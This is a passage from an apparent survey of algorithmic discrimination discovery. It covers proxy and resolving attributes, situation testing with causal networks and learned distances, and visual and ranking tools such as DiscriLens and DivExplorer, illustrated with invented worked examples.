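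A decision shows unresolved discrimination if at least one path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the decision without passing through any resolving attribute. It shows potential proxy discrimination if a path between them runs through a proxy. The two definitions differ in how they treat attributes that have not been labelled as either resolving or a proxy. Suppose race influences how long people have lived at their current address, and nobody has decided whether that is a fair reason for refusing credit. An analyst who takes what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint treats every path as suspect unless a resolving attribute justifies it, and so would leave this attribute out of the comparison. An analyst who takes the benevolent viewpoint accepts every path unless it runs through a proxy, and so would keep the attribute in.

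Dropping a proxy does not always remove its influence. Suppose P measures how often people in a neighbourhood fall behind on their bills, and an applicant's credit score X rises or falls by β for each unit of P. A model computes a rating R = λ₁P + λ₂X. To find the proxy's total influence, Kilbertus and colleagues imagine setting P to a fixed value p without changing anything that comes before it in the graph. The part of the rating that depends on p is then

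(λ₁ + λ₂β)p

Removing P from the model makes λ₁ zero but leaves λ₂βp, because the credit score still depends on the neighbourhood. The model has to include P with a weight of −λ₂β to cancel that term. Nearest-neighbour comparisons have the same problem. An analyst who drops the postcode but matches people on their credit scores is still partly matching them on where they live. Matching on X − βP would avoid this, but the analyst would need to know β.

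Researchers do not agree on what makes an attribute a proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that no single clear definition exists. Under one legal account, which *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) attributes to Prince and Schwarcz, whether an attribute is a proxy depends on why it is useful for prediction. A postcode is a proxy if it predicts defaults only because it is associated with race. If it predicts them for some other reason, using it may be indirect discrimination, but not proxy discrimination.

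Even the standard examples are disputed. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* examines an applicant's major as a possible proxy for gender, although the major is the usual example of a resolving attribute. Lenders (2024), in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination*, makes the opposite point about postcodes, which may indicate an applicant's financial means as well as their race.

### What the law accepts as a reason

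In a discrimination case, the claimant points to someone outside the protected group who fared better, and the employer may reply that the two were not comparable because the job needed something the claimant lacked. Iritie and Lenders explain in *From Laws to Algorithms* that European law requires the people compared to be in similar situations. Unequal treatment can be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate, and they give a genuine job requirement as an example of such a justification.

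The data-mining papers use "genuine occupational requirement" more loosely than EU law does. In the Employment Equality Directive of 2000, it is a narrow exception that lets an employer select on a characteristic related to the protected ground, for example by setting a maximum age for new firefighters. The ability to drive a truck is a neutral requirement, so it falls under the rules on indirect discrimination. If it puts women at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

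The EU Court of Justice considered a neutral requirement of this kind in *Kalliri* (2017). Greece required all applicants to its police academy to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. The court accepted that effective policing was a legitimate aim, but noted that some police work needs little physical strength and that the academy could test applicants' physical ability directly. It left the final decision to the Greek courts. An analyst who matched applicants on height would have found women and men treated alike, and would have missed the disadvantage to women. An attribute belongs in the comparison if the job requires it, not merely because the employer used it.

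### Three sets of attributes in German credit

In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini tested how much the choice of attributes affected their neighbour comparison on the German credit dataset. They ran it with all the attributes, then with only those about credit and property, then with only those about credit. The distribution of differences between protected and unprotected neighbours changed little, although the high values rose as they removed attributes.

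The check cannot distinguish between two possible reasons for the rise. With fewer attributes, the neighbours have less in common, so some of the larger differences may come from legitimate reasons that the distance no longer includes. But the removed attributes may also have included proxies that had been hiding unequal treatment.

The distribution can also stay the same while different people are labelled as victims. If removing the property attributes raises one woman's difference from 0.05 to 0.15 and lowers another's from 0.15 to 0.05, the distribution does not change. But at a threshold of 0.10, the first woman is now labelled instead of the second. A better check would also compare the lists of labelled people.

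### Taking the attributes and weights from a causal network

The 2011 distance adds up the differences between two people without weighting each attribute by how much it matters to the decision. Lenders gives the example of two loan applicants who each differ from a third in one respect, one in credit history and the other in the amount requested. Both can be the same distance from the third, even if credit history matters far more to the loan decision.

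*Situation Testing-Based Discrimination Discovery* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) proposes a five-step solution that uses a causal Bayesian network. Such a network is a causal graph with a table for each attribute, giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values.

1. The analyst obtains a network, either by learning it from the decision records or by asking experts.
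2. The program keeps only the direct causes of the decision, leaving out the protected attribute.
3. For each of these causes, it estimates how much the probability of a favourable decision would change if one person's value replaced the other's and the remaining causes stayed the same.
4. It multiplies this effect by the ordinary gap between the two values and adds up the results.
5. It finds the k nearest protected and k nearest unprotected people and compares their decisions, as in the 2011 method.

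The distance between two people x and y is therefore

d(x, y) = Σ |effectᵢ| × gapᵢ

where the sum covers the direct causes. Zhang and Wu (2017), in *Anti-discrimination learning*, illustrate it with seven invented college applicants:

| Applicant | Major and score | Height and weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (woman) | CS, B | both low | rejected |
| 2 (man) | CS, B | both high | admitted |
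| 3 (woman) | CS, A | both low | rejected |
| 4 (man) | CS, A | both medium | admitted |
| 5 (woman) | CS, C | low height, medium weight | rejected |
| 6 (man) | CS, C | high height, medium weight | rejected |
| 7 (man) | EE, B | both low | rejected |

If every attribute except sex counts equally, the man most similar to applicant 1 is applicant 7, who differs from her only in major. The college rejected him too, so the comparison gives no sign of discrimination. But height and weight have no effect on admission. Once the program drops them, her closest match is applicant 2, who has the same major and score, and the college admitted him.

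The effects also change how much each step in the score adds to the distance. In computer science, the college admitted one of the two applicants with an A, one of the two with a B and neither of the two with a C. If these rates reflect causal effects, moving from B to A doesn't change the chance of admission, while moving from B to C lowers it by 50 percentage points. If the gap between neighbouring grades is 0.5, the distance is 0 between A and B and 0.25 between B and C. The same step could add a different amount in electrical engineering, because the program estimates each effect with the other causes held fixed.

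We can use the same reasoning to judge which of a rule miner's contexts to trust. In the earlier example of a college that accepted 50% of men and 42% of women, dividing applicants by score alone was misleading because it left open the path from sex through major to admission. A miner that produces millions of contexts will produce many with this fault.

Zhang and Wu show that it is enough to check the subgroups defined by all the direct causes together. If none of these exceeds the threshold, no subgroup from any other division that blocks the indirect paths will exceed it either. This replaces an enormous search with a single division of the data, but the subgroups can be tiny. Six direct causes with four values each give 4,096 combinations, more than four for every person in German credit. For small samples, they describe a looser test, which requires the difference in a subgroup to stay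 below the threshold with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Data can pass this test even if there is severe discrimination in a small share of subgroups, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to find niches.

Zhang and colleagues report that their neighbour method was accurate and efficient on a real dataset. How well it works on other datasets depends on the quality of the network.

### What the alternatives assume

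In 2014 Koray Mancuhan and Chris Clifton used a Bayesian network for a different purpose, to calculate the confidence of classification rules. Ordinary rule mining needs enough people who match a rule's whole condition. A network can estimate the confidence even for a rare combination, because it uses tables that each cover fewer attributes and so draw on more records. Its arrows don't have to represent causes, but it has to capture the relevant dependencies. If it omits an interaction that makes older women fare worse than their age and sex would separately suggest, the estimate will understate their disadvantage.

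Hajian, Bonchi and colleagues learned another type of network and used random walks through it to look for individual and group discrimination, favouritism and genuine requirements. Zhang and Wu object that building this network is impractical when there are many attribute values. They also find it unclear how the number of walks relates to a meaningful measure, such as a difference in acceptance rates.

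The propensity scores of Qureshi and colleagues avoid the need for a full network by giving more weight to unprotected people who resemble the protected group. The method still depends on which attributes go into the score. In the bank example, 80% of applicants from the north are black, so the propensity score there is 0.8 and each white northerner gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each white southerner gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted refusal rate for white applicants is then

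(12 × 4 + 8 × 0.25) / (20 × 4 + 80 × 0.25) = 50%

This equals the rate for black applicants, so the difference of 0.30 disappears. If the area is a proxy, the weighting has hidden the discrimination.

Zhang and Wu add that propensity scores give a correct causal estimate only if the measured attributes satisfy a condition called strong ignorability, which an analyst cannot verify without causal knowledge. Including more attributes can even increase the bias. Suppose a company promotes women to a senior grade only if they are exceptionally good at their jobs. The women in that grade will be better on average than the men, so equal bonuses within the grade may hide a further disadvantage to women.

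Lenders and Calders (2021), in *Learning a Fair Distance Function for Situation Testing*, learn the weights directly from the decisions. Their distance is

d(x, y) = √( Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² )

The program chooses weights that bring people with the same decision close together and move people with different decisions apart. It compares women only with women and men only with men, so an attribute such as height gains no weight merely because it distinguishes the sexes. Let Sᵢ be the average squared gap on attribute i between people with the same decision, and Dᵢ the average between people with different decisions, each added over the two groups. The program minimises

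Σ wᵢ(Sᵢ − Dᵢ) + λ Σ wᵢ²

where λ controls the penalty for large weights. If the weights cannot be negative, the solution is

wᵢ = max(0, Dᵢ − Sᵢ) / 2λ

An attribute therefore gets more weight the more it separates people with different decisions. Lenders proves that the best weight is zero for any attribute related to the decision only through the protected attribute. For example, if height predicts wages only because men are taller and better paid, then within each sex the well-paid and the badly paid have the same distribution of heights. Dᵢ and Sᵢ are then equal, so height gets a weight of zero. In a finite sample, the weight may still be slightly above zero.

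Lenders tested the method on simulated employees whose wages depended on their skills and working hours. The datasets also contained one, four or seven height-like attributes that depended only on sex, and a biased decision-maker wrongly gave some women low wages. In one version women tended to work fewer hours, which the simulation treated as a legitimate explanation for lower pay. Lenders and Calders report that the learned distance improved situation testing, especially when the data contained irrelevant attributes. The test favoured the method because those attributes met exactly the condition in the proof.

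The thesis also scores a rejected woman by the acceptance rate among her k nearest men alone, without comparing it with the rate among similar women. If an employer accepts 80% of equally qualified women and men, every rejected woman would score about 0.8 even without discrimination. Lenders therefore sets the threshold near the top of the scores that rejected men receive from the same calculation. Iritie and Lenders object that this assumes the decisions about men were fair, although some men may have benefited from favouritism. In 2024 they restored the comparison with similar protected people and added a significance test. They also replaced the fixed k with a maximum distance, which is closer to the legal requirement of a similar situation but leaves people with unusual attributes without a score if nobody comparable is nearby.

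### Whether a learned distance absorbs the bias

A distance learned from biased decisions can absorb the bias, depending on how the decision-maker discriminated. In the bank example, the area affects the decision even among people of the same race. Among black applicants, 37% of pairs with different decisions live in different areas, against 27% of pairs with the same decision. Among white applicants, the figures are 58% and 20%. Lenders' proof therefore does not apply, and the area receives a positive weight, so the program tends to match northerners with other northerners. The refusal gap of 0.30 then shrinks or disappears.

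The outcome would be different if the bank refused black applicants from the north but treated white northerners like everyone else. The area would still receive a positive weight, because it predicts decisions among black applicants. But white applicants from the same area would have received loans, so comparing the two groups would show the difference. Learned distances can therefore detect unequal treatment of people with the same attributes, but a biased criterion that the bank applies to everyone becomes part of the definition of similarity.

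Some researchers have asked people to judge similarity instead. Lenders mentions one proposal based on human ratings of 200 cases and another in which people compare pairs. *What's fair about individual fairness* argues that such judgments can carry the same biases the measure is supposed to detect, and that asking more people will not remove them. It adds that someone must decide which features are fair to consider before building the distance, so the distance cannot be used to make that decision.

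### Limits of the causal remedy

Zhang and colleagues' causal distance has the same limitation. If the bank selects by area, the area is a direct cause of the decision and so remains part of the distance calculation. Zhang and Wu acknowledge that the method covers only direct discrimination. For indirect discrimination, they use a separate method that traces influence along particular paths in the graph and requires the analyst to specify which attributes are proxies.

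Hidden causes are another difficulty. Zhang and Wu assume that the unmeasured influences on each attribute are independent of those on every other attribute and on the decision. In the Italian funding data, an applicant's reputation could have affected both the number of publications and the reviewers' scores. If so, leaving reputation out of the network would overstate the effect of publications on the scores and give publications too much weight in the distance.

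Networks learned from data can also be unstable. Lenders notes that one arrow can change the results considerably, because an attribute counts only if an arrow leads directly from it to the decision. Suppose the learning program misses the arrow from major to admission in the example with seven applicants. Applicants 2 and 7 are then at a distance of zero from applicant 1, since all three have a B. The admission rate among applicant 1's closest male matches falls from 100% (one of one) to 50% (one of two), although the college's decisions have not changed.

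More data would reduce this instability but would not always identify the right graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even after an analyst has labelled the resolving attributes, no criterion based only on observed data can always determine whether a statistically optimal predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Two causal graphs can produce exactly the same data even though the protected attribute's influence passes through a resolving attribute in one and partly bypasses it in the other. This requires at least one graph to contain an independence that its arrows do not imply, for example because two influences cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such independences can arise naturally when people design predictors, as in the credit-score example, where the designer chooses one weight to cancel another.

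An analyst can still calculate how much of a disparity depends on a disputed attribute. Iritie and Lenders set out a formula by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders for the explained part of a difference in acceptance rates:

Σ [P(e | unprotected) − P(e | protected)] × P*(accepted | e)

Here e is a value of the disputed attribute, and P* is the average of the two groups' acceptance rates at that value. Suppose the bank had refused 52 of the 80 black applicants from the north and 11 of the 20 white ones, and made the same decisions as before in the south. The total difference would be 0.35. The average acceptance rate would be 40% in the north and 90% in the south, so the explained part would be (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.4 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.30. The remaining 0.05 needs another explanation even if the area is a legitimate reason. Whether the bank must also answer for the 0.30 depends on why it uses the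 area and whether a court accepts that reason.

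## Helping analysts read long and overlapping itemsets, 2011–2020

Once an analyst has decided which attributes are legitimate reasons for a decision, every comparison must hold all of them fixed, which makes the itemsets long and the groups small. Four resolving attributes with three ranges each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If 1,000 applicants, half of them women, are spread evenly over these combinations, each contains about six women and six men. A fifth attribute with three ranges would raise the number of combinations to 243 and leave about four people in each.

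Groups this small often differ by chance. If a lender decided every application by tossing a coin, the acceptance rates of six women and six men would differ by more than 0.25 about 39% of the time. Around 31 of the 81 combinations would therefore exceed a threshold of 0.25 without any discrimination.

Long itemsets are also hard to understand, even when the difference is real. Wang and colleagues found one that covers students who were absent for more than seven days, viewed 20 to 66 announcements, raised their hands 23 to 50 times and have their father as the responsible parent. A teacher can't easily picture these students, and the list doesn't show which condition matters, because some may be there only to make the comparison fair.

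### Why findings about overlapping groups do not add up

Every itemset must include the resolving attributes but can also include others. With five other attributes of three ranges each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions of each of the 81 combinations, or 82,944 itemsets, and every applicant matches 32 of them. The same problem occurs with other kinds of data. Jentner (2023), in *Visual Pattern Analytics for Event Sequences*, notes that pattern mining can easily generate millions of patterns, many too large and complex to make sense of.

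Someone who reads such findings one at a time can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose 18 women and 18 men have the same income and credit history. A program reports three itemsets, each adding one condition: renting a home, wanting a used car, or having moved within the past year. Six women and six men meet all three conditions, and everyone else meets exactly one.

| Group | Women refused | Men refused | Risk difference |
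|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a home | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.40 |
| Wants a used car | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.40 |
| Moved within the past year | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.40 |
| Meets all three conditions | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Meets only one condition | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 |

The first three rows cover 18 women, eight of whom the bank refused. Adding the rows together gives 30 women and 18 refusals because some women are counted more than once. Five of the eight refused women appear in all three rows. Among people who meet only one condition, women and men fare equally, so an official who opened separate inquiries into renters, car buyers and recent movers would investigate the same problem three times. If the program also discarded groups of fewer than 15 people, it would drop the only itemset that locates the problem, which covers the 12 people who meet all three conditions.

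Three itemsets with the same sizes and refusal rates could also describe 30 different women. To tell the two situations apart, the analyst needs to know how many people the itemsets share. Each person is either inside or outside each itemset, so m overlapping itemsets can form up to 2^m − 1 regions, not counting the region outside all of them. Three itemsets can form seven regions, four of which are occupied in the example. Seven itemsets can form 127, and 20 can form more than a million, although the number of occupied regions can't exceed the number of people.

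### Scores for items instead of rules

Analysts can avoid reading thousands of rules by summarising them by the items they contain. *Visual data mining for higher-level patterns* (Gao and Berendt, 2011) defined new measures for ranking items and rules and displayed the results in interactive charts. Its tool, DCUBE-GUI, calculates risk scores for single items and pairs of items from rules mined with the Pisa group's DCUBE system. An analyst can start with foreign workers, for example, and then look at young foreign workers. Scores for pairs are much easier to read than rules with five conditions, but a pair does not show which other conditions made the comparison fair.

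Bettina Berendt and Sören Preibusch tested the tool on 20 people, who imagined they were social workers advising clients on loan applications. They looked at screenshots for nine scenarios and chose the best advice for each client. *Better decision support through exploratory discrimination-aware data mining* (Berendt and Preibusch, 2014) reports that the participants readily identified the factors that raised or lowered the risk and turned them into correct recommendations. But the scenarios were deliberately clear-cut and nobody used a rival tool, so the trial could not show whether the scores worked better than a list of rules.

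### An experiment on hiding or highlighting discriminatory rules

Berendt and Preibusch then ran a larger experiment on whether software should hide or highlight rules that mention protected attributes. They reasoned that a loan officer who never sees a rule about women may be less likely to apply it, but that hiding a fixed list of attributes does not help anyone discover a new form of discrimination, such as discrimination against mothers at work. Being a parent hardly predicts whether someone is a woman, so a search for stand-ins for sex could miss parenthood, and the analyst has to notice the combination of sex and parenthood first.

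They recruited 215 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to one of six versions of the experiment. The 111 participants in three of the versions played bank clerks who decided on loans. The 104 in the other three played employees of an anti-discrimination agency who predicted whether the bank would grant the loans.

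After three practice tasks, each participant judged six applications using four rules, shown as bars. Each rule favoured or opposed the loan with a level of certainty. Participants had to average the certainties on each side and choose the side with the higher average. They were also told not to discriminate by nationality, age, gender or marital status. The plain version showed all the rules unmarked, the highlighting version marked in red those that mentioned one of the four attributes, and the hiding version contained no such rules.

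In the plain and highlighting versions, the researchers set the certainties so that counting the discriminatory rules reversed the answer. For example, suppose the rules in favour have certainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and those against have 0.5 and 0.6. The averages are 0.65 and 0.55, so the answer is yes. Now suppose the 0.9 rule mentions age and the 0.5 rule mentions nationality. A participant who ignores both has 0.4 in favour and 0.6 against, so the answer becomes no.

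Participants made significantly more correct decisions with hiding or highlighting than with the plain version, without taking longer. In the agency setting, those who saw no discriminatory rules got 184 of 240 decisions right (76.7%). Hiding and highlighting did not differ significantly in the number of correct decisions. This is slightly surprising, because hiding also made the task easier. Participants in that version could average all four rules, while those in the highlighting version first had to discard two.

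The difference between hiding and highlighting appeared in the reasons participants gave. For each application, they rated 12 possible reasons as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant. Bank clerks identified the legitimate reasons more accurately when the software hid the discriminatory rules. For the agency employees, Berendt and Preibusch also measured whether participants correctly reported the factors in the rules, including the discriminatory ones. Participants scored higher with highlighting than with hiding, but the difference missed the study's significance threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.02). The measure is also a poor test of detection in the hiding version, since participants could get a perfect score without noticing any discrimination. The evidence for hiding the rules from decision-makers is therefore stronger than the evidence for highlighting them for monitors.

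Among the bank clerks from whom the discriminatory rules were hidden, between 3% and 14% still gave at least one protected attribute as a reason. Some participants seem to have inferred that applicants with children were married. Comments from others suggested that they saw no problem with a rule that favoured applicants with a protected attribute, although such a rule disadvantages everyone without it. In a later article, *Toward accountable discrimination aware data mining*, Berendt and Preibusch proposed design strategies that combine algorithms with attention to user interfaces and human behaviour.

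The experiment used four rules at a time, each with two conditions, which is far simpler than a rule miner's output. Its results can help a designer decide whether to show a protected attribute, but not how to make hundreds of overlapping itemsets readable.

### FairVis and FairSight

Two visual tools from 2019 deal with larger numbers of groups, or with individuals, but neither displays overlaps. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) lets analysts choose attributes such as race and sex and see a model's error rates for every combination as marks on a line. For analysts who don't know where to look, the system divides the records into clusters of similar people and lists the clusters with the worst results. It describes each cluster by the attributes that vary least within it, as measured by entropy. In the COMPAS data about reoffending, among people who were not rearrested,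 the model wrongly classified 43% of African-American men as risky, compared with about 29% of people overall. One suggested cluster contained 249 people, mostly white women with felony charges, and had a rate of 39%. Clusters don't overlap, but their descriptions are only approximate, so an analyst who investigated white women charged with felonies would be looking at a somewhat different group from the one with the 39% rate. Cabrera and colleagues did not test the system with users, and *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes it as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might arise.

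Ahn and Lin's *FairSight* (2019) is a tool for examining rankings, such as a list of loan applicants from most to least creditworthy. For each person, it finds the four most similar people and calculates how far apart the ranking places them. Like the consistency measure, this calculation takes neighbours from either group, so it can miss discrimination when the groups live apart. Ahn and Lin demonstrated the tool on 250 records from German credit, where they removed marital status as a proxy because almost all the men were single and most of the women were married or divorced. That pattern comes from the dataset's faulty documentation, so the tool had detected a coding error. In a study with 20 participants, FairSight users found the right information 95% of the time and users of Google's What-If Tool 80% of the time, on nine questions that both tools could answer. But FairSight reports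 on individuals and whole groups, and does not identify the itemsets in which unequal treatment occurs.

### How DiscriLens finds its itemsets

DiscriLens, a tool Wang and colleagues built in 2020, combines rule mining with charts designed for overlapping groups. The analyst supplies the data, a trained model and a protected group. The program then works in four steps.

1. It searches for the attributes that directly influence the outcome, using an algorithm called Fast Greedy Equivalence Search. This algorithm adds arrows to a causal graph as long as they improve its fit to the data, then removes any it doesn't need. DiscriLens needs only the arrows that lead directly to the outcome, not the complete graph. It leaves out the protected attribute and any proxies, and suggests the remaining direct causes as resolving attributes.
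2. It divides numerical attributes into ranges. The method, called minimum description length, adds a boundary only if it reveals more about the outcome than it costs to describe.
3. It mines classification rules with FP-Growth.
4. It looks for pairs of rules that are identical except that one covers the protected group and the other covers everyone else. If their confidences differ by more than a chosen threshold, and the shared conditions include every resolving attribute and no proxies, those conditions form a discriminatory itemset.

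In an example from the Adult data, the itemset describes federal employees with a low level of education who work more than 65 hours a week. The model predicts a low income for all the women in this group and for 80% of the men. The difference is 0.20, so the itemset would appear at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.25.

This example compares predictions of the unfavourable outcome, whereas the formal definition compares predictions of the favourable one. With two possible outcomes the difference is the same size, but a program that mined only favourable rules would miss the most extreme cases. If a model rejects every woman in a group, the rule predicting acceptance for those women has zero support, so FP-Growth will not list it.

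The program counts differences in both directions, so it also finds itemsets in which the protected group does better. It applies the labels "resolving" and "proxy" only after mining the rules, so the analyst can change a label and see the new itemsets without repeating the mining.

### A scatter plot, a matrix and a diagram of overlaps

The analyst begins with a scatter plot in which each point is an itemset, positioned by group size and risk difference. Sliders let the analyst raise the threshold and keep only the more severe cases.

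The attribute matrix shows the conditions of each itemset, with one row per itemset and one column per attribute. The filled part of a cell marks the range or value that the itemset requires. Two rows that differ in a single condition therefore look almost the same, a similarity that is much harder to see in two written lists. The colour shows which group is worse off, and a stronger colour means a larger difference. A small symbol beside each row shows the size of the group and the two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. Charts in the column headings show how the outcomes vary with each attribute. The analyst can drag attributes into or out of the resolving set.

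DiscriLens first groups the rows of itemsets into collections that share the same values for their resolving attributes. Two itemsets from different collections can't include the same person, because they differ in the value of at least one resolving attribute. The resolving attributes therefore prevent many overlaps, even though they make the itemsets longer. Itemsets can overlap only within a collection, where they differ in their additional attributes. If one itemset lies entirely inside another, the program hides the smaller one's row until the analyst expands the larger one.

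RippleSet is the part of DiscriLens that displays the remaining overlaps. It draws a separate circle for each group of members that belong to exactly the same sets. It places the circles of a set next to each other, and the analyst can outline them to see the whole set. An ordinary Euler diagram instead draws each set as a closed shape and lets the shapes overlap, which becomes hard to read with more than about three sets.

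RippleSet would draw four circles for the 36 loan applicants above. One would hold the 12 people who meet all three conditions, and the other three would hold eight people each. The outline of each itemset would surround the shared circle and one of the others. Each person would appear as a mark, round for the protected group and square for everyone else, solid for a favourable decision and hollow for an unfavourable one. In the shared circle, five of the six round marks and one of the six square marks would be hollow. In the other circles, equal numbers of round and square marks would be hollow. An analyst could see from this that the three findings have a common source, which their identical risk differences do not show.

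Wang and colleagues chose this design after trying two others. One divided an area into irregular cells, whose sizes people found hard to compare. The other was a conventional Euler diagram, which became too cluttered.

### The test with 16 postgraduates

To test DiscriLens, Wang and colleagues recruited 16 engineering postgraduates with experience of machine learning. Each participant used DiscriLens and a baseline that combined an Euler diagram with a table they could search, sort and filter. They used one tool on the Adult data, which had few discriminatory itemsets, and the other on student performance data, which had many. The researchers assigned the datasets at random, varied the order and gave every participant a 20-minute tutorial.

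The participants had four tasks, with two to four questions each:

- compare the degree of discrimination under different choices of resolving attributes
- find the person who would face the most discrimination
- find an itemset in which the degree of discrimination varies
- find a person whom two models would both discriminate against

Participants answered significantly more accurately with DiscriLens in every condition except the second task with the smaller collection of itemsets (p = 0.09). They also worked significantly faster. The time advantage was less clear with the larger collection, because some participants gave up on difficult tasks when using the baseline, which shortened their times.

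Wang and colleagues had expected people to find DiscriLens harder to understand than the baseline, and ten of the 16 participants said it looked complicated at first. But participants rated it easier to understand. With the baseline, 12 participants went back and forth between the possible answers and checked each one, while with DiscriLens ten worked out an answer from the charts before they looked at the options.

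The baseline made some of this advantage likely. The first and fourth tasks required participants to compare different definitions of discrimination or different models, and Wang and colleagues say that Euler diagrams support neither comparison. The second and third tasks are fairer tests of how well people can read the itemsets. All four tasks had correct answers that participants could find in the charts, so the study measured reading accuracy, not whether people could tell a real disadvantage from a coincidence in a small group.

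### Predicting students' test scores

Wang and colleagues also worked with two machine-learning experts and a professor who had taught for more than ten years. Their data described students by nine attributes, such as absences and how often they raised their hands. The models predicted whether a student would score above 69 in a test. Female students were the protected group, and the threshold was 0.25.

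DiscriLens suggested four resolving attributes, which the professor accepted: announcements viewed, hands raised, days absent and which parent was responsible for the student. Female and male students had high scores at different rates in the training data, but the scatter plot showed no discriminatory itemsets. When the professor removed absences and the responsible parent from the resolving attributes, some appeared. The professor took this as confirmation that the removed attributes explained the difference between the sexes.

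Another possible explanation is that, with four resolving attributes, some groups were too small for FP-Growth to list. Removing two attributes merges these groups into larger ones, which could reveal a difference that had been there all along. The professor's conclusion also depends on whether the attributes are legitimate reasons to expect a lower score. Frequent absence might well be one, but it is harder to see why the responsible parent should be.

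But when the models predicted scores for students outside the training data, many discriminatory itemsets appeared, and most of them put male students at a disadvantage. Models trained on the much larger Adult dataset did not become more discriminatory on new records. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trained on more data may be more stable, or that the new Adult records may have resembled the training records more closely.

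For XGBoost, the most accurate of six models, every discriminatory itemset included the condition of more than seven days of absence. The model predicted high scores for almost everyone with fewer absences, so its predictions for them could differ little between the sexes. The strongest colour marked the students who met the four conditions quoted near the start of this section. Within this group, men who were very active in discussions were more likely to face unequal treatment.

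The charts also helped the experts compare models. They rejected a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour model because these had itemsets with larger differences. A random forest, the second most accurate model, shared four of XGBoost's five itemsets and had others of its own, so one expert preferred XGBoost for its fairness as well as its accuracy. Logistic regression and a support vector machine mostly disadvantaged different students than XGBoost did. Choosing between these models means deciding which students matter more, and a single fairness score would not have shown this.

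Finally, the expert tried to correct the random forest with Reject Option, a method that changes a model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group. Applying it to every itemset above the threshold lowered accuracy and created new disadvantages for female students. The expert then limited it to itemsets with especially large differences and to students whom the professor considered hard-working, such as those who missed few classes or participated actively. This version lost less accuracy and created fewer new disadvantages.

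Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because a correction that covers fewer students has fewer chances to introduce errors. The correction also left the differences in the other itemsets in place. The case shows that analysts can use itemsets to direct a correction to particular people, but it doesn't show that hard-working students have a stronger claim to one than other students.

### Speed, size and the analyst's choices

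DiscriLens handles one protected attribute at a time. An analyst can examine sex and then race, but cannot define older foreign women as the protected group, which the Pisa group's lists of protected combinations allow.

The program took about six minutes to process 4,000 records with 14 attributes on an ordinary dual-core computer: two minutes for the causal search, one for FP-Growth and three for comparing rules. Analysts can wait that long for a single run, but Wang and colleagues give no timings for larger datasets, and more attributes can multiply the number of rules.

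Wang and colleagues have not checked whether people can read RippleSet when more than seven itemsets overlap. They also tested DiscriLens only as a whole, so nobody knows how much RippleSet contributed to the better results. The attribute matrix alone might have produced most of the benefit. They warn that users faced with too many itemsets may give up on the detailed charts and simply try to reduce the risk differences in the scatter plot. Later researchers have tried to prune the list of itemsets automatically before anyone reads it.

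The professor's more basic concern was that two analysts might draw opposite conclusions from the same data because they had chosen different attributes. The student case had already shown how easily this can happen, since moving two attributes turned an empty scatter plot into one with findings. Wang and colleagues recommend trying several choices and comparing the results to see which findings depend on a disputed attribute.

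## Ranking and pruning overlapping subgroups, 2021–2026

Even with good charts, an analyst has to read the itemsets one by one. In 2021, *Looking for Trouble*, by Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, introduced DivExplorer, a program that scores every itemset, ranks the results and drops those that add little to a shorter itemset. They built it to check machine-learning models, so the analyst supplies each person's attributes, the model's prediction and the true outcome.

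### Divergence and its division among items

The score, called divergence, is the rate of some outcome in the itemset minus the rate in the whole dataset:

Δ(I) = f(I) − f(D)

Here I is the itemset, D is the dataset and f is a rate, such as the share of applicants refused. For the COMPAS data, Pastor and colleagues used the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk. This rate was 8.8% overall and 30.8% among African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior offences, a divergence of 0.220.

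DivExplorer uses an ordinary itemset miner to find every itemset above a minimum support, and counts the outcomes at the same time. With the minimum set at 1%, this took under 20 seconds on five datasets and under 150 seconds on German credit. An earlier program, Slice Finder, stops adding items to a group once its results are bad enough, so it can miss a worse group inside it. Pastor and colleagues compared the two on 50,000 artificial records with ten yes-or-no attributes, planting errors where the attributes a, b and c were all 0 or all 1. DivExplorer ranked those two combinations first. Slice Finder, on its default settings, stopped at pairs such as a = b = 0, and it found the full combinations only after the researchers raised its threshold.

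To show which items matter most in an itemset, DivExplorer uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Suppose a bank has these refusal rates:

| Group | Refusal rate | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 20% | 0 |
| Renters | 30% | 0.10 |
| People who want a used car | 22% | 0.02 |
| Renters who want a used car | 40% | 0.20 |

If we start with renting, it contributes 0.10 and the used car adds 0.10. If we start with the used car, it contributes 0.02 and renting adds 0.18. Averaging over the two orders gives renting a Shapley value of 0.14 and the used car 0.06, which add up to the itemset's divergence of 0.20. For longer itemsets, the program averages over every order (24 for four items). In the COMPAS itemset above, prior offences contributed most, followed by race, while being male contributed little.

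Shapley values can understate the importance of items that describe the same people. If all the renters wanted used cars and nobody else did, each item would have a divergence of 0.20, and so would the pair, but each item's Shapley value would be only 0.10. Pastor and colleagues therefore let users look up the divergence of every shorter version of an itemset.

### Dropping items that barely change the result

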